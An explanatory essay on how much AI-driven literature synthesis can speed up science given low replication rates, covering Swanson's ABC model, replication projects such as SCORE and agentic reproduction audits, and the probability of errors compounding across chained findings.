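# How much automated literature synthesis can speed up science when much of the published record is unreliable

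## What literature synthesis is, and what makes a record flawed

Literature synthesis means finding, pooling or combining published results to reach a conclusion or hypothesis without running new experiments. Researchers have always done this by hand when writing review articles or looking up what others have tried. Some have used software for it since the 1980s, and large language models (AI systems that learn from huge collections of text and answer in ordinary language) now read more papers than any person could. Many people expect such systems to speed up science because a search takes minutes, while an experiment may take years. But in several fields, replication projects have failed to confirm about half or more of the published findings they tested, so a system that reads everything will take in many wrong results.

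### Undiscovered public knowledge

In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, argued that a conclusion can follow from published papers and still be unknown to everyone, because the papers that supply its premises lie in separate fields whose researchers do not read one another's work. He called such conclusions undiscovered public knowledge. Searching papers for them, usually with software, grew into a research field called literature-based discovery (LBD).

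Swanson and Smalheiser (1996), in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, trace the problem to specialisation. Scientists cope with a growing literature by splitting into subfields, each small enough for one person to follow. The possible connections between subfields, which nobody has the job of checking, then multiply much faster than the papers do. Ten subfields make 45 pairs, and a hundred make 4,950.

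Swanson's method is now called the ABC model. Suppose nutrition researchers find that a mineral (A) lowers levels of a hormone (B). Skin specialists, who publish in other journals, find that high levels of the same hormone make a rash (C) worse. Anyone who reads both sets of papers can infer that the mineral might help against the rash, though no paper mentions the two together. Swanson's first case had this form, with fish oil as A and Raynaud's disease, a circulatory disorder, as C.

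Swanson and Smalheiser require that for a conclusion to be hidden in this way between two literatures, the literatures must be complementary and noninteractive. They are complementary if their arguments join up, and noninteractive if they share no articles, neither cites the other, and no third paper cites them together. The citation test is only a proxy for whether anyone has already made the connection, since someone may have done so without publishing it.

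Swanson and Smalheiser say they do not mean an ABC inference to prove the link between A and C, only to draw attention to a link that may deserve a test. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, for instance because the mineral lowers the hormone too little to matter, or raises something else that inflames the skin. Software adds a more basic problem, because many LBD programs register only that two terms occur together. *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (Kastrin, Cestnik and Lavrač, 2025) distinguishes such co-occurrence from a stated relation such as "treats". If the mineral *raised* the hormone, a co-occurrence search would return the same A, B and C, but the sensible advice to patients would be the opposite.

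Researchers run the model in two ways. In open discovery they start from A alone, collect the Bs that papers connect with it, and follow those to candidate Cs that nobody has yet connected with A. In closed discovery they already suspect a link between A and C, and search for the Bs that might explain it. (The letters vary. Swanson and Smalheiser start their open search from the disease, C, and look for A.) Open discovery has more promise but produces far more candidates. If A has a hundred Bs and each B has a hundred Cs, the search returns up to 10,000 candidates. In an essay for a 2023 OECD volume, four LBD practitioners, including Smalheiser and Hahn-Powell, call the number of such chains in the literature "astronomical" and see filtering them as the real task.

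Closed discovery is often called hypothesis testing, which can mislead newcomers. Bekhuis (2006) explains in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* that "testing" here means looking for supporting evidence in other papers. The clinical trial or laboratory experiment still has to follow.

### Four things synthesis can deliver

Conclusions that nobody has drawn are only one form of undiscovered public knowledge. Davies (1989), in *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification*, also lists unnoticed refutations and independent pieces of evidence that are weak alone but would be strong if combined. Claims about AI and "the literature" tend to treat such things as one. It helps to separate four products because they depend on the quality of the record in different ways, and current systems produce some better than others.

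**Finding** means locating an answer that somebody has already published. Much of what limits it is access to searchable text rather than the tool's intelligence. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find the papers containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the name of a weather pattern, and compared the results with a list of 102 that specialists had compiled by systematic search. The best tool found 42 papers without a university library login and 82 with one, and another went from 15 to 79. One publisher's website blocked a tool's automated requests even for free articles, and one journal's older papers exist online only as scanned images, which no phrase search can match. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) describes a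 harder test, in which seven AI research agents had to find the original measurements of how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. The best agent missed about half of the references that experts had collected.

**Pooling** means combining many studies of the same question to get one better answer. The standard method is meta-analysis, a statistical average that gives more weight to more precise studies. Pooling can settle an old hypothesis and make Davies's weak pieces of evidence useful, but it doesn't create new hypotheses. It also needs studies that measure comparable things. Smalheiser and colleagues point to medical case reports, where several doctors may describe much the same reaction in patients too different for a conventional meta-analysis.

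**Combining** means joining findings about different questions into a hypothesis that none of the papers contains. The ABC model is an example. AI systems now write fluent overviews of whole fields, but combining requires more than an accurate overview. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools the full text of all 102 papers, and two experts who graded the resulting syntheses blind found them largely accurate but lacking in insight. Similarly, in a small biology trial reported in *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts who compared literature reviews side by side rated human drafts above those of AI research agents, by a wide margin on suggestions for further research. Both studies used tools that ordinary subscribers could buy at the time, so they don't establish the limits of stronger systems.

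**Predicting** means using earlier papers to state in advance how an experiment will come out. A good predictor could save a laboratory from running experiments that are bound to fail. Unlike the other products, a prediction can be scored clearly, because the experiment eventually has a result. *RAP* (2026), a study of whether AI agents can foresee which research will attract attention, cites Luo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models beat human experts at predicting results in neuroscience. It also cites a 2026 paper whose title includes the claim that skill at scientific reasoning "does not reliably translate" into skill at scientific forecasting.

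### From title words to full papers

Swanson worked from titles, at first largely by hand. He and Neil Smalheiser then built Arrowsmith, a program that takes two sets of article titles, one for A and one for C, and lists the words they have in common. It ignores about 5,000 words that are too general to be useful. Someone who knows the subject then has to sort through the remaining words, which are possible Bs. Later programs also used abstracts, and replaced raw words with entries from medical dictionaries so that synonyms counted as one concept. Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu reviewed 176 papers in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* (2019) and found that titles with abstracts had become the usual input and that few systems used full text.

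The next method was word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers. A program adjusts the numbers until words used in similar contexts have similar lists. In 2019 Tshitoyan and colleagues did this for about 500,000 words from 3.3 million abstracts in materials science. They then ranked materials by how similar their lists were to the list for "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. High-ranking materials that no paper had described as thermoelectric became candidates for testing.

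The new technique had more in common with the old one than its mathematics suggests. *How Much New Knowledge is Hidden in Scientific Text?*, an essay on the history of these methods, explains that the embedding program approximates a table of a quantity called pointwise mutual information:

PMI(x, y) = log [ P(x, y) / (P(x) · P(y)) ]

Here P(x) is the probability that word x appears in a short stretch of text, and P(x, y) is the probability that x and y both appear in it. If each word appears in 1% of stretches, they would appear together in 0.01% by chance. If they actually appear together in 0.1%, the ratio is ten, and the words are connected in some way. So an embedding, like Arrowsmith, is based on which words appear together. Neither can distinguish a careful trial of 5,000 patients from a careless one of 12 if the two abstracts use the same words.

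Language models let a user give a system a problem together with its constraints, and the system can follow a chain of reasoning in sentences and write out a hypothesis as a scientist would. The essay questions whether this escapes the old limits, because a model that learns to produce probable text may have trouble with ideas that are improbable and right. This objection applies most strongly to a model that answers from memory. A system that opens the full paper can check how many patients a trial enrolled and whether the analysis fits the question, which may be its most useful ability when the record is flawed. But a system can read a paper and still misjudge it. In the test by Al Kalbani and colleagues, all three tools correctly identified the 18 papers that dealt substantively with the weather pattern, but they also classed between 40% and 79% of the 84 passing mentions as substantive.

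### How a published record goes wrong

Scientists use three words for whether a result can be repeated, and some authors swap two of them. Suppose a trial finds that a supplement shortens colds.

- **Reproducibility** is getting the same result from the same data and the same analysis. A second analyst runs the original team's calculation on the original team's numbers. A failure points to a slip in the code, a missing file or a wrong description of the method.
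- **Robustness** is getting a similar result from the same data with other reasonable analyses. The analyst might put back three patients whom the team excluded, or adjust for age. If the benefit vanishes, it depended on a choice that could as well have gone the other way.
- **Replicability** is getting a similar result when someone tests the same question on new data. Another team recruits new patients with colds.

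A finding can pass the earlier checks and fail the last. An invented data set is perfectly reproducible.

Four main sources of error produce many published findings that do not replicate. *Small samples* make results depend heavily on chance, which distorts estimates of even real effects. Suppose a treatment truly improves a score by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation is the typical spread between people), and a study compares 25 treated patients with 25 untreated ones. By the usual statistical threshold, the result counts as positive only if the measured difference exceeds about 0.55 standard deviations. Roughly one such study in ten would meet that threshold, and it would correctly show a benefit but overstate the effect size (how large the difference is) almost threefold or more.

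*Selective analysis* means trying several analyses and reporting only one that found an effect. When no effect exists, an analysis still passes the usual significance threshold 5% of the time. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Analyses of the same data set overlap, so the true figure is usually lower, but still above the 5% that readers assume. Researchers can do this in good faith, since each choice may look sensible when they make it.

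*Publication bias* arises because positive results are more likely to be published than negative ones. If 200 laboratories each test a drug that does nothing, about five will find a statistically significant benefit by chance. If only those five publish, a reader will find five trials in favour of the drug and none against. All five papers may be honest and competent, and reading them carefully will not reveal the other 195 trials.

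*Fraud* is the invention or falsification of data. Unlike the other flaws, it lets a researcher choose the result. A fraudulent paper can report a large sample and a clean analysis, so it may show none of the signs of a weak study.

### Measuring speed-up

Speed-up is the number of findings established per year with a tool, divided by the number without it. A finding counts as established when a test has confirmed it and it holds up on new data. The yearly number is then a product:

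established findings = hypotheses tested × hit rate × share of confirmed findings that hold up

The hit rate is the share of tested hypotheses that the test confirms. A laboratory might test 20 hypotheses a year, confirm 10% of them and publish those two results, of which one holds up. If a program then proposes 1,000 hypotheses a year, the laboratory still has the staff and equipment to test only 20. If the program's ideas are no better than the laboratory's own, the speed-up is 1. If the program chooses well enough to double the hit rate, and the confirmed findings are as sound as before, the speed-up is 2. Synthesis can also increase the number of tests by saving reading time or sparing the laboratory an experiment that others have already done.

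The number of papers per year fails as a measure for a related reason. Suppose the same laboratory lowers its standards, so that its tests confirm 20% of hypotheses but only a quarter of the confirmed findings hold up. It now publishes four papers instead of two but still establishes only one finding. LBD's history shows a similar gap between papers and findings. Smalheiser and colleagues refer to 1,928 publications on the subject as of October 2021, but to only about 25 specific hypotheses from the leading groups and a few others, some of which had been confirmed by experiments. Most of the research had gone into methods.

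Established findings also differ in value. Smalheiser and colleagues give the example of dexamethasone, a steroid that helps patients with COVID-19. The hypothesis that similar steroids also help is very likely true but unsurprising. The researchers argue that, other things being equal, the further a hypothesis departs from current knowledge, the less likely it is to be true. A tool could therefore raise its hit rate by proposing safer ideas. The resulting speed-up would meet the definition but be worth much less than its size suggests.

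## Replication projects: how much of the published record holds up

Scientists can measure the last factor in the speed-up formula, the share of confirmed findings that hold up. They repeat published studies on new data and count how often they get the same result. The largest project of this kind so far is SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which published its main results in *Nature* in April 2026. DARPA, the US military's research agency, paid for it because it wanted tools that predict which findings will replicate, and testing such tools requires a large set of findings that have already been retested.

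### SCORE

SCORE covers the social and behavioural sciences. Its 865 researchers sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields including criminology, economics, psychology and sociology (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026).

Replication on new data was the most expensive part, and only some of the papers went through it. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues) reports on 274 positive claims from 164 papers. The replicators used the original materials where they could get them, and other researchers reviewed each plan before the work began. A replication counted as a success if it gave a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original. By that criterion, 151 of the 274 claims (55%) replicated.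 Some papers supplied several claims, and when the team weighted every paper equally, the rate was 49% (95% confidence interval 44% to 55%). Rates for single disciplines ranged from 42.5% to 63.1%, but some rest on too few papers to rank the disciplines reliably.

The effects were also smaller in the replications. Tyner and colleagues converted them to a common scale, Pearson's r, a correlation that is 0 when two quantities are unrelated and 1 when they move together perfectly. The median was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for, so at the median that share fell from about 6% to about 1%.

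Researchers who plan an experiment from published effect sizes can recruit too few people if those effects are overstated. About 125 people are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25. If the true correlation is 0.10, a study of that size has only about a 20% chance of detecting it, and the researchers would need nearly 800 people to reach 80%.

The 49% also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried thirteen criteria and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. Suppose the original study found a correlation of 0.25, and a very large replication finds 0.10 with a narrow margin of error. The replication succeeds by the usual criterion, because its result is significant and in the same direction, but it fails by a criterion that requires the two estimates to agree. The usual criterion is enough for a reader who needs only the direction of an effect, but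 not for one who wants to pool effect sizes.

Two further SCORE papers used the original data. Miske and colleagues looked for the data behind 600 papers and found that they were available for 24%. They then tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and succeeded at least approximately for 74% and precisely for 54%. Results reproduced approximately for 91% of papers when the original team had released both data and code, but for 38% when the checkers had to rebuild the data set from public sources such as a census.

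Aczel and colleagues tested robustness by giving the data from 100 papers to independent analysts, at least five per paper, who each chose their own way to answer the original question. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect size, and 57% came within 0.2. The conclusions agreed more often, with 74% of the analyses supporting the original one, 24% finding no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% finding the opposite.

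Software can now rerun the calculations in thousands of papers. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, ran a language model over 4,452 sets of data and code from five economics journals, and it flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices. Rerunning the calculations is a real test of a paper, but passing it gives little information about what new data would show. The Center for Open Science reports that another SCORE team compared the project's measures of repeatability and credibility and found them only weakly related.

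### Laboratory biology

Swanson's first case joined two bodies of biomedical research, and replication rates in biomedicine look lower than in SCORE. *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science* (Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, 2026) drew experiments at random from papers that mainly Brazilian teams had published between 1998 and 2017. The experiments used one of three common methods: a dye test for living cells, a technique that measures gene activity, or a maze that measures anxiety in rodents. Earlier replication projects in biology had mostly selected famous papers or a single disease, rather than selecting by method.

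Fifty-six laboratories carried out 143 replications of 56 experiments, working from a protocol that left out the original paper and its results. A committee that had not seen the replication results then rejected 53 replications for reasons such as too few samples or too many departures from the protocol. That left 90 replications of 45 experiments.

When the initiative pooled the replications of each experiment, 9 of the 45 (20%) showed a significant effect in the original direction. The most generous of its five criteria required the original estimate to fall within the range that the replications would predict for one more study. This was true of 17 of 39 experiments (44%), but the range widens when replications disagree, which makes the criterion easier to meet. The average of one group was 80% higher than that of the other in the typical original experiment, but only 8% higher in the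 typical replication. The paper also reports a ratio of 1.71 between original and replicated effects, which makes the gap look smaller because it compares roughly 1.8 with roughly 1.08, on a scale where 1 means no effect.

Drug companies had encountered the problem long before. They rely on academic findings for ideas about which molecules to target, and they repeat the key experiments before investing. In 2011 Prinz, Schlange and Asadullah of Bayer reported in *Believe it or not* that published data fully agreed with the company's own results in only 20% to 25% of 67 projects. A year later Amgen reported that its scientists had reproduced 6 of 53 landmark cancer findings. Critics called the company reports biased because outsiders could not inspect the raw data, but Ioannidis (2024), in *2024 Association of American Physicians Presidential Address*, argues that later independent projects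 have shown similar patterns.

The first large public project retested 100 psychology studies. The New York Times (2026) gives its success rate as 39%, based on the replicating teams' own judgement of whether they had found the same result. The rate was 36% when measured by statistical significance, as the Open Science Collaboration reported in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (2015). In economics, Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments for *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016), and 11 of them replicated. A project in cancer biology followed in 2021. All five public projects can be roughly compared because each recorded whether the replication was significant in the original direction.

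| Project | What it retested | Significant in the original direction | Effect size in the replications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 2015 | 100 studies from three journals | 36% | About half the original |
| Economics, 2016 | 18 laboratory experiments from two journals | 61% | About two-thirds of the original |
| Cancer biology, 2021 | 50 experiments from prominent papers | 39% of originally positive results | 85% smaller |
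| SCORE, 2026 | 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences | 49% | Median r of 0.10, against 0.25 |
| Brazilian initiative, 2026 | 45 biomedical experiments | 20% | Median difference of 8%, against 80% |

The cancer biology figure does not show how few of the project's planned experiments were completed. Ioannidis recounts that its organisers designed 193 experiments, started 87 and completed 50. A replication took 197 weeks on average. The other experiments were not completed because the published methods lacked necessary details and the original investigators could not supply them. A system that reads every cancer paper would be missing the same details, and it could not ask the original laboratory for them.

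### Machine learning

Machine learning ought to be the easiest field to check, because an experiment is a program that anyone with the code, the data and enough computing power can run again. In July 2026 SAI, a research-review company that the University of Chicago computer scientist Chenhao Tan co-founded, published an attempt to do this for the 168 papers chosen for oral presentation at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the top 0.7% of nearly 24,000 submissions.

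SAI's agents downloaded each paper's code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the output with the paper, claim by claim. 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, gives the results. SAI completed the exercise for 105 papers, and most of the others had released no code. The agents reproduced more than 80% of the claims for 8 papers and more than 40% for 34. In the median paper they reproduced 28% to 30%. (Another Chinese report, by 程 (2026), in *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题*, counts the 8 and the 34 out of 92 papers that had at least five checkable claims. The shares would then be 9% and 37% instead of 8% and 32%.)

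"Not reproduced" meant only that the agents did not end up with the number in the paper, which could happen for many reasons. These figures therefore do not show that more than nine in ten of the best papers are wrong. Some code would not run, lacked a file, or relied on other software that had since changed. Four papers used models that their providers had taken offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments. The agents never ran some other experiments, stopped some early, and could not fit some on their hardware. When SAI left those out, the median rose to between 42% and 50%. Money was part of the problem. SAI put the median cost of rerunning a paper in full at about $8,900, and the highest at almost $2.2 million.

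Some cases look worse than untidiness. One paper claimed that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), but the version its team released trained 6.31%. Another included a table of scores from a judging model that appears nowhere in the code. Even so, 程 warns against assuming that a failed reproduction means fraud.

A second effort at the same conference used coding agents to try to reproduce the major claims of accepted papers, following Hugging Face's guide *Reproducing ICML 2026*. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. They verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and fully reproduced 266, about 12%. In 23%, they found at least one claim that was false or in dispute. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, so the result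 of a single audit of any of those papers would have depended on who did the checking.

Missing code may be a larger problem than wrong results. In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues had an AI agent inspect 100 randomly chosen papers from NeurIPS, another leading conference. Of these, 87 came with code, but only 8 had code that the agent could locate for every result it tried to trace.

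These audits mostly measure reproducibility, the weakest of the three tests. They check whether a method gets the score its inventors reported on the same data, but seldom whether it would outperform competing methods on another data set. Machine learning therefore has no replication rate comparable to SCORE's 49%.

### What a failed replication leaves open

When a replication fails, the original finding may still be true, because the replication may have been too small to detect it. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. SCORE's replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects *as large as the original studies reported*, but they had less power to detect smaller ones. For example, a study needs about 330 people to have 99.6% power to detect a correlation of 0.25. If the true correlation is 0.10, the same study will find a significant result a little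 less than half the time. Some of SCORE's failed replications therefore probably tested real effects that are much smaller than the published ones, so the low replication rate and the shrunken effects partly reflect the same fact.

Low statistical power was a problem in the Brazilian replications. The organisers planned for 95% power, but measurements varied far more than in the original papers, about four times as much in the gene-activity experiments. Either the replicating laboratories had less control over their experiments, or the original papers understated the variation, for instance because someone had dropped outliers or mislabelled an error bar. When the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative counted only the 35 experiments whose replications had adequate power, the share that was significant in the original direction rose from 20% to 26%. This suggests that low power accounts for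 a small part of the failures.

Conditions also change from one laboratory to the next. Cells may not grow as the paper says, a supplier may send a different reagent, and in the Brazilian project the COVID-19 pandemic closed laboratories halfway through. The organisers recorded departures from the protocol in 95% of replications. They point out that theirs was a "one-shot" project, in which each team fixed its method in advance, whereas scientists normally adjust a method until it works. One-shot projects probably underestimate replicability, while adjusting until the expected result appears probably overestimates it.

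In the Brazilian project, up to three laboratories repeated the same experiment, which helps show how much of the disagreement between results comes from differences in conditions. If differences between laboratories explained all of it, the original result should differ from the replications about as much as the replications differ from one another. It differed more, by a median ratio of 1.21. So conditions account for much of the disagreement, and something about the published results accounts for some of the rest.

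The drop in effect sizes need not be due to misconduct. SCORE and the Brazilian initiative retested only positive findings, and studies that reach significance tend to have been helped by chance. Replications don't get the same help on average, so the average effect would have fallen even if every original researcher had been careful and honest. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and Tyner and colleagues say they expected some decline because of it.

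This is an important excuse for the original researchers, but it does little to make the literature more reliable for synthesis, because journals have already selected for significant results in the same way. Ioannidis cites a finding that 96% of biomedical papers from 1990 to 2015 that reported P values claimed at least some significant results. Anyone who takes effect sizes from such papers will overestimate them for the same reason that the replications fell short. Changed conditions may also excuse the researchers without helping the reader. If an experiment works only with a trick that the paper doesn't mention, the finding may be true, but a reader who has only the paper can't use it.

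A paper's main conclusion can also hold even if one of its results fails to replicate. The Brazilian team selected the first significant comparison in each paper, which often came from a preliminary experiment or involved a low dose of a drug.

### How far the samples reach

Cost and feasibility limited what each of these projects could retest. The Brazilian initiative comes closest to a random sample of a biomedical literature, but it covers only three methods in one country, and it excluded experiments that cost more than about $1,300 to repeat or needed materials that nobody sells. Its organisers say the extent of the problem in biomedicine as a whole remains unknown. The cancer biology project chose highly cited papers and did not complete three-quarters of its planned experiments, and nobody knows whether those were more reliable than the ones it repeated.

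SCORE started from a broad sample, but its replicators could only use studies that could be repeated with new data. Its papers are also at least eight years old, and many journals in these fields have since begun to require authors to share data and code. The Center for Open Science acknowledges that newer work may hold up better. No large project has yet replicated, on new data, a sample of papers from the years when researchers began using AI systems to help write them.

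The evidence from clinical medicine is mixed and indirect, since it comes from checking existing trial data rather than testing treatments on new patients. Ioannidis and colleagues requested data from the teams behind trials in two journals with strict data-sharing rules. Almost half sent it, and the reanalysis gave very similar results to the published ones. John Carlisle, an editor at an anaesthesia journal, demanded the raw data behind many of the trials that researchers submitted to him, and concluded that 30% to 40% were either fraudulent or hopelessly muddled. The findings may differ largely because of who was willing to share data and because Carlisle saw papers before publication.

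For physics, chemistry and materials science there is no broad estimate of this kind, only anecdotes. 程 describes a chemist named Pios, whose AI model predicted a boiling point that disagreed with a 75-year-old database. Pios checked the original papers and found that the database was wrong. One case can't show whether such errors are common or rare. Applying "half of published findings fail" to battery materials means extrapolating from psychology and management research, and the figure could be much too high or too low.

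### Whether pooling repairs the record

If single studies are unreliable, the natural remedy is to average many of them. Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson tested that remedy in *Comparing meta-analyses and preregistered multiple-laboratory replication projects* (2020), using 15 psychological effects that had both a meta-analysis of the published literature and a large joint replication by many laboratories. The laboratories fixed their analysis in advance and reported whatever they found, so selective analysis and publication bias could hardly have influenced their results.

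On average, the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large as the replications did, and the difference was statistically significant for 12 of the 15 effects. This gap is no better than the one SCORE found between single studies and their replications, where the median effect fell by a factor of 2.5, although the two comparisons involve different effects and different scales. Averaging cancels errors that fall on both sides of the true value. If journals print mostly the studies that overestimate an effect, averaging more of them makes the estimate more precise but still too high.

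Kvarven and colleagues tried three statistical corrections for publication bias, and none substantively improved the results. Trim-and-fill assumes that small studies should scatter evenly around the true effect. If studies appear to be missing on the low side, it adds imaginary ones to mirror those on the high side. PET-PEESE fits a line through the results to see whether less precise studies report larger effects, then extends the line to estimate what a perfectly precise study would have found. A selection model estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published, and reweights the studies to compensate.

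All three methods have to infer missing results from the published ones. Small studies may report larger effects because journals rejected those with disappointing results, but they may also have used stronger treatments or more responsive participants, and it is often impossible to tell which explanation is right from the published numbers alone. Selective analysis adds to the difficulty because it alters the results of published studies. An AI system that applies the same corrections to more papers will have the same problem. It might do better if it can find evidence that an ordinary meta-analysis leaves out, such as unpublished theses or trials that were registered but never reported.

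Some researchers dispute that the 15 comparisons discredit meta-analysis. *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur, VanderWeele and Frank, 2022) reanalysed the data and argued that the gap between the two kinds of estimate remains unexplained. A meta-analysis covers many versions of an experiment, while a multi-laboratory project usually repeats one version, which may be a weak one. The 15 effects are also a small sample from a single field, and scientists tend to organise large replications when they already have doubts, so dividing every published average by three would be a mistake.

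Still, the multi-laboratory replications also averaged fairly small studies from many laboratories, so the comparison does not count against averaging itself. The organisers chose which laboratories to include before anyone had a result, and they included every result.

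## Theory: what happens to errors when findings are combined

Replication projects measure how often single findings hold up. A system that combines findings depends on several, and we can use simple probability to calculate how errors in them affect its conclusion.

### How likely a positive finding is to be true

Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, calculated the probability that a statistically significant result is true. The calculation uses a study's power (1 − β), its significance threshold (α, usually 0.05) and R, the ratio of true to false hypotheses that a field tests.

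Suppose a field tests 1,000 hypotheses and 100 are true, so that R is 1/9. With 80% power, the studies detect 80 of the true ones. At a threshold of 0.05, they also give positive results for 45 of the 900 false ones. So 80 of the 125 positive findings, or 64%, are true. Dividing these counts by the number of false hypotheses gives the general formula for this share, the positive predictive value (PPV):

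PPV = (1 − β)R / [(1 − β)R + α]

Ioannidis then adds bias, u, the share of results that should have been negative but that researchers report as positive, for instance through selective analysis. If u is 0.10, researchers turn 2 of the 20 missed effects and about 86 of the 855 correct negatives into positive findings. Now only 82 of about 213 positive findings, or 39%, are true. The formula becomes:

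PPV = [(1 − β)R + uβR] / [(1 − β)R + uβR + α + u(1 − α)]

Pauker (2005), in *The Clinical Interpretation of Research*, gives a simpler version for the unbiased case, in which a positive result multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by power divided by α. That factor is 16 in the example, and bias cuts it to 5.7. Larger studies can't fully make up for this. Ioannidis (2007), in a reply to critics also called *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, points out that even when chance errors shrink to zero, bias limits the PPV to R/(R + u), which is 53% here.

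Leaving negative results unpublished has a similar effect. If ten teams test each of the 1,000 hypotheses without bias, at least one team will get a positive result for 40% of the false ones. If a program has only the positive papers and accepts every hypothesis that has at least one, only 22% of the hypotheses it accepts will be true.

Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, object that the argument is partly circular. The bias term weakens every study so much that none can provide more than modest evidence, so the assumptions already contain the pessimistic conclusion. Ioannidis answered that the probability of a finding being true ranges from 0.1% to 85% in his examples, and that it would probably be below 50% for most research outside large or randomised studies even without bias. Wren (2005), in *Truth, Probability, and Frameworks*, raises the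 more basic problem that nobody knows R in advance, so the formula is better for seeing what makes findings more or less reliable than for estimating how many are false.

Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) use the same framework to show that replication raises the PPV. In the example, a second positive study raises it from 64% to 97% without bias, and from 39% to 78% with bias if the bias affects each study separately.

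### Chains of findings

An ABC inference needs both of its links to hold. If each link holds with probability p and their errors are independent, a chain of k links holds with probability pᵏ. Setting p to SCORE's replication rate of 49% gives 0.24 for two links and 0.12 for three. A replication rate is only a rough stand-in for the probability that a finding is true, and this one comes from social science, so these figures illustrate the arithmetic and do not estimate the reliability of hypotheses in medicine or chemistry. If p were 0.9, a chain of three links would hold 73% of the time, and if p were 0.2, a chain of two would hold only 4% of the time.

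Improvements in p compound too. A filter that raised p from 0.49 to 0.70 would double the chance that a two-link chain holds and almost triple the chance for a three-link chain.

Assuming independence is reasonable when the links come from literatures that don't interact, as Swanson's method requires. It is less reasonable for two claims from the same paper, which is why Tyner and colleagues also gave a rate that weights every paper equally. If the two links either both hold or both fail, the chain holds 49% of the time, compared with 24% if they are independent.

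Software can also misread what a paper reports. Belikov, Rzhetsky and Evans (2020), in *Detecting signal from science*, used two programs to extract claims from abstracts about how one gene regulates another. One program's extractions were 95% accurate and the other's 25%. If a misread link counts as false, the better program would lower the chance of a sound two-link chain from 24% to 22%, and the worse one to less than 2%. Both programs are older than the language models that now do much of this reading.

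### How effects shrink along a chain

Ioannidis's model treats every hypothesis as either true or false, but real effects come in all sizes. *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?* reworks his model to allow for this. Effect size matters in a chain of findings because a link can be real but too weak to carry an effect through to the next one.

In a simple linear chain, A is related to C only through B, and the correlation between A and C is the product of the two links. The median correlation in SCORE's original studies was 0.25, and two links of that size give 0.0625. The median in the replications was 0.10, which gives 0.01. The sample needed to detect a correlation grows with the inverse of its square, so an 80% chance of detecting the smaller correlation takes about 78,500 people instead of 2,000, or about 39 times as many.

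A team that trusted the published figures would therefore recruit 2,000 people. If the replications were right, the team would have about a 7% chance of a significant result, compared with 5% by chance alone. These medians also come from social science. In biochemistry, a drug may block an enzyme almost completely, and two links of 0.8 would still multiply to 0.64.

### Sound links that do not connect

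The product rule depends on the assumption that A and C have no connection except through B. Cook (2019), in *Nearly parallel is nearly transitive*, treats correlations as cosines of angles and obtains an exact relation, which in terms of correlations is:

r(AC) = r(AB) · r(BC) + g · √(1 − r(AB)²) · √(1 − r(BC)²)

Here g is the correlation between A and C that remains after allowing for B. It can be anything from −1 to 1, and it is zero in the simple chain. If g is unknown, two links of 0.25 allow almost any correlation between A and C, from −0.875 to 1. R-bloggers' *Correlation is not transitive, in general at least* derives that even the sign is known only if the squares of the two correlations add up to more than 1. Two equal links would each have to exceed about 0.71. Safer and Watson (2008), in *Using Correlation in Studies of Studies*, consider how strong links from different studies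 must be to guarantee a given correlation between A and C. To guarantee even 0.25, two equal links would each have to reach 0.79.

Good Morning America describes a real case from baseball. Among New York Yankees batters, those who hit more triples tended to have more base hits, and those with more base hits tended to hit more home runs. Yet triples and home runs were negatively correlated. A likely reason is that triples take speed and home runs take strength, and both add to a player's base hits.

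Without such knowledge, the inference is still better than nothing. *When is correlation transitive?*, an essay on the mathematics, argues that two positive links make a positive A–C correlation more likely on average, though not certain. A commenter on the essay says that the product of the two correlations is a sensible estimate only for someone who knows nothing else about the three variables; knowing what causes what is more useful.

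Even a reliable correlation between A and C would not show that changing A changes C. Suppose a soap removes yellow stains from fingers, and people with yellow fingers get lung cancer more often. Both links are sound, but the soap will not prevent cancer, because smoking causes both the stains and the disease. Two true links can also fail to combine because they hold under different conditions. A drug may lower a hormone in mice at a dose that no person could tolerate, while the hormone worsens a disease only in people.

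### Why a weak chain may still be worth testing

The chance that a hypothesis is true can be higher than the 24% chance that both links hold, because several Bs may connect A with C. If three independent paths each hold with probability 0.24, the chance that at least one holds is 1 − 0.76³, or 56%.

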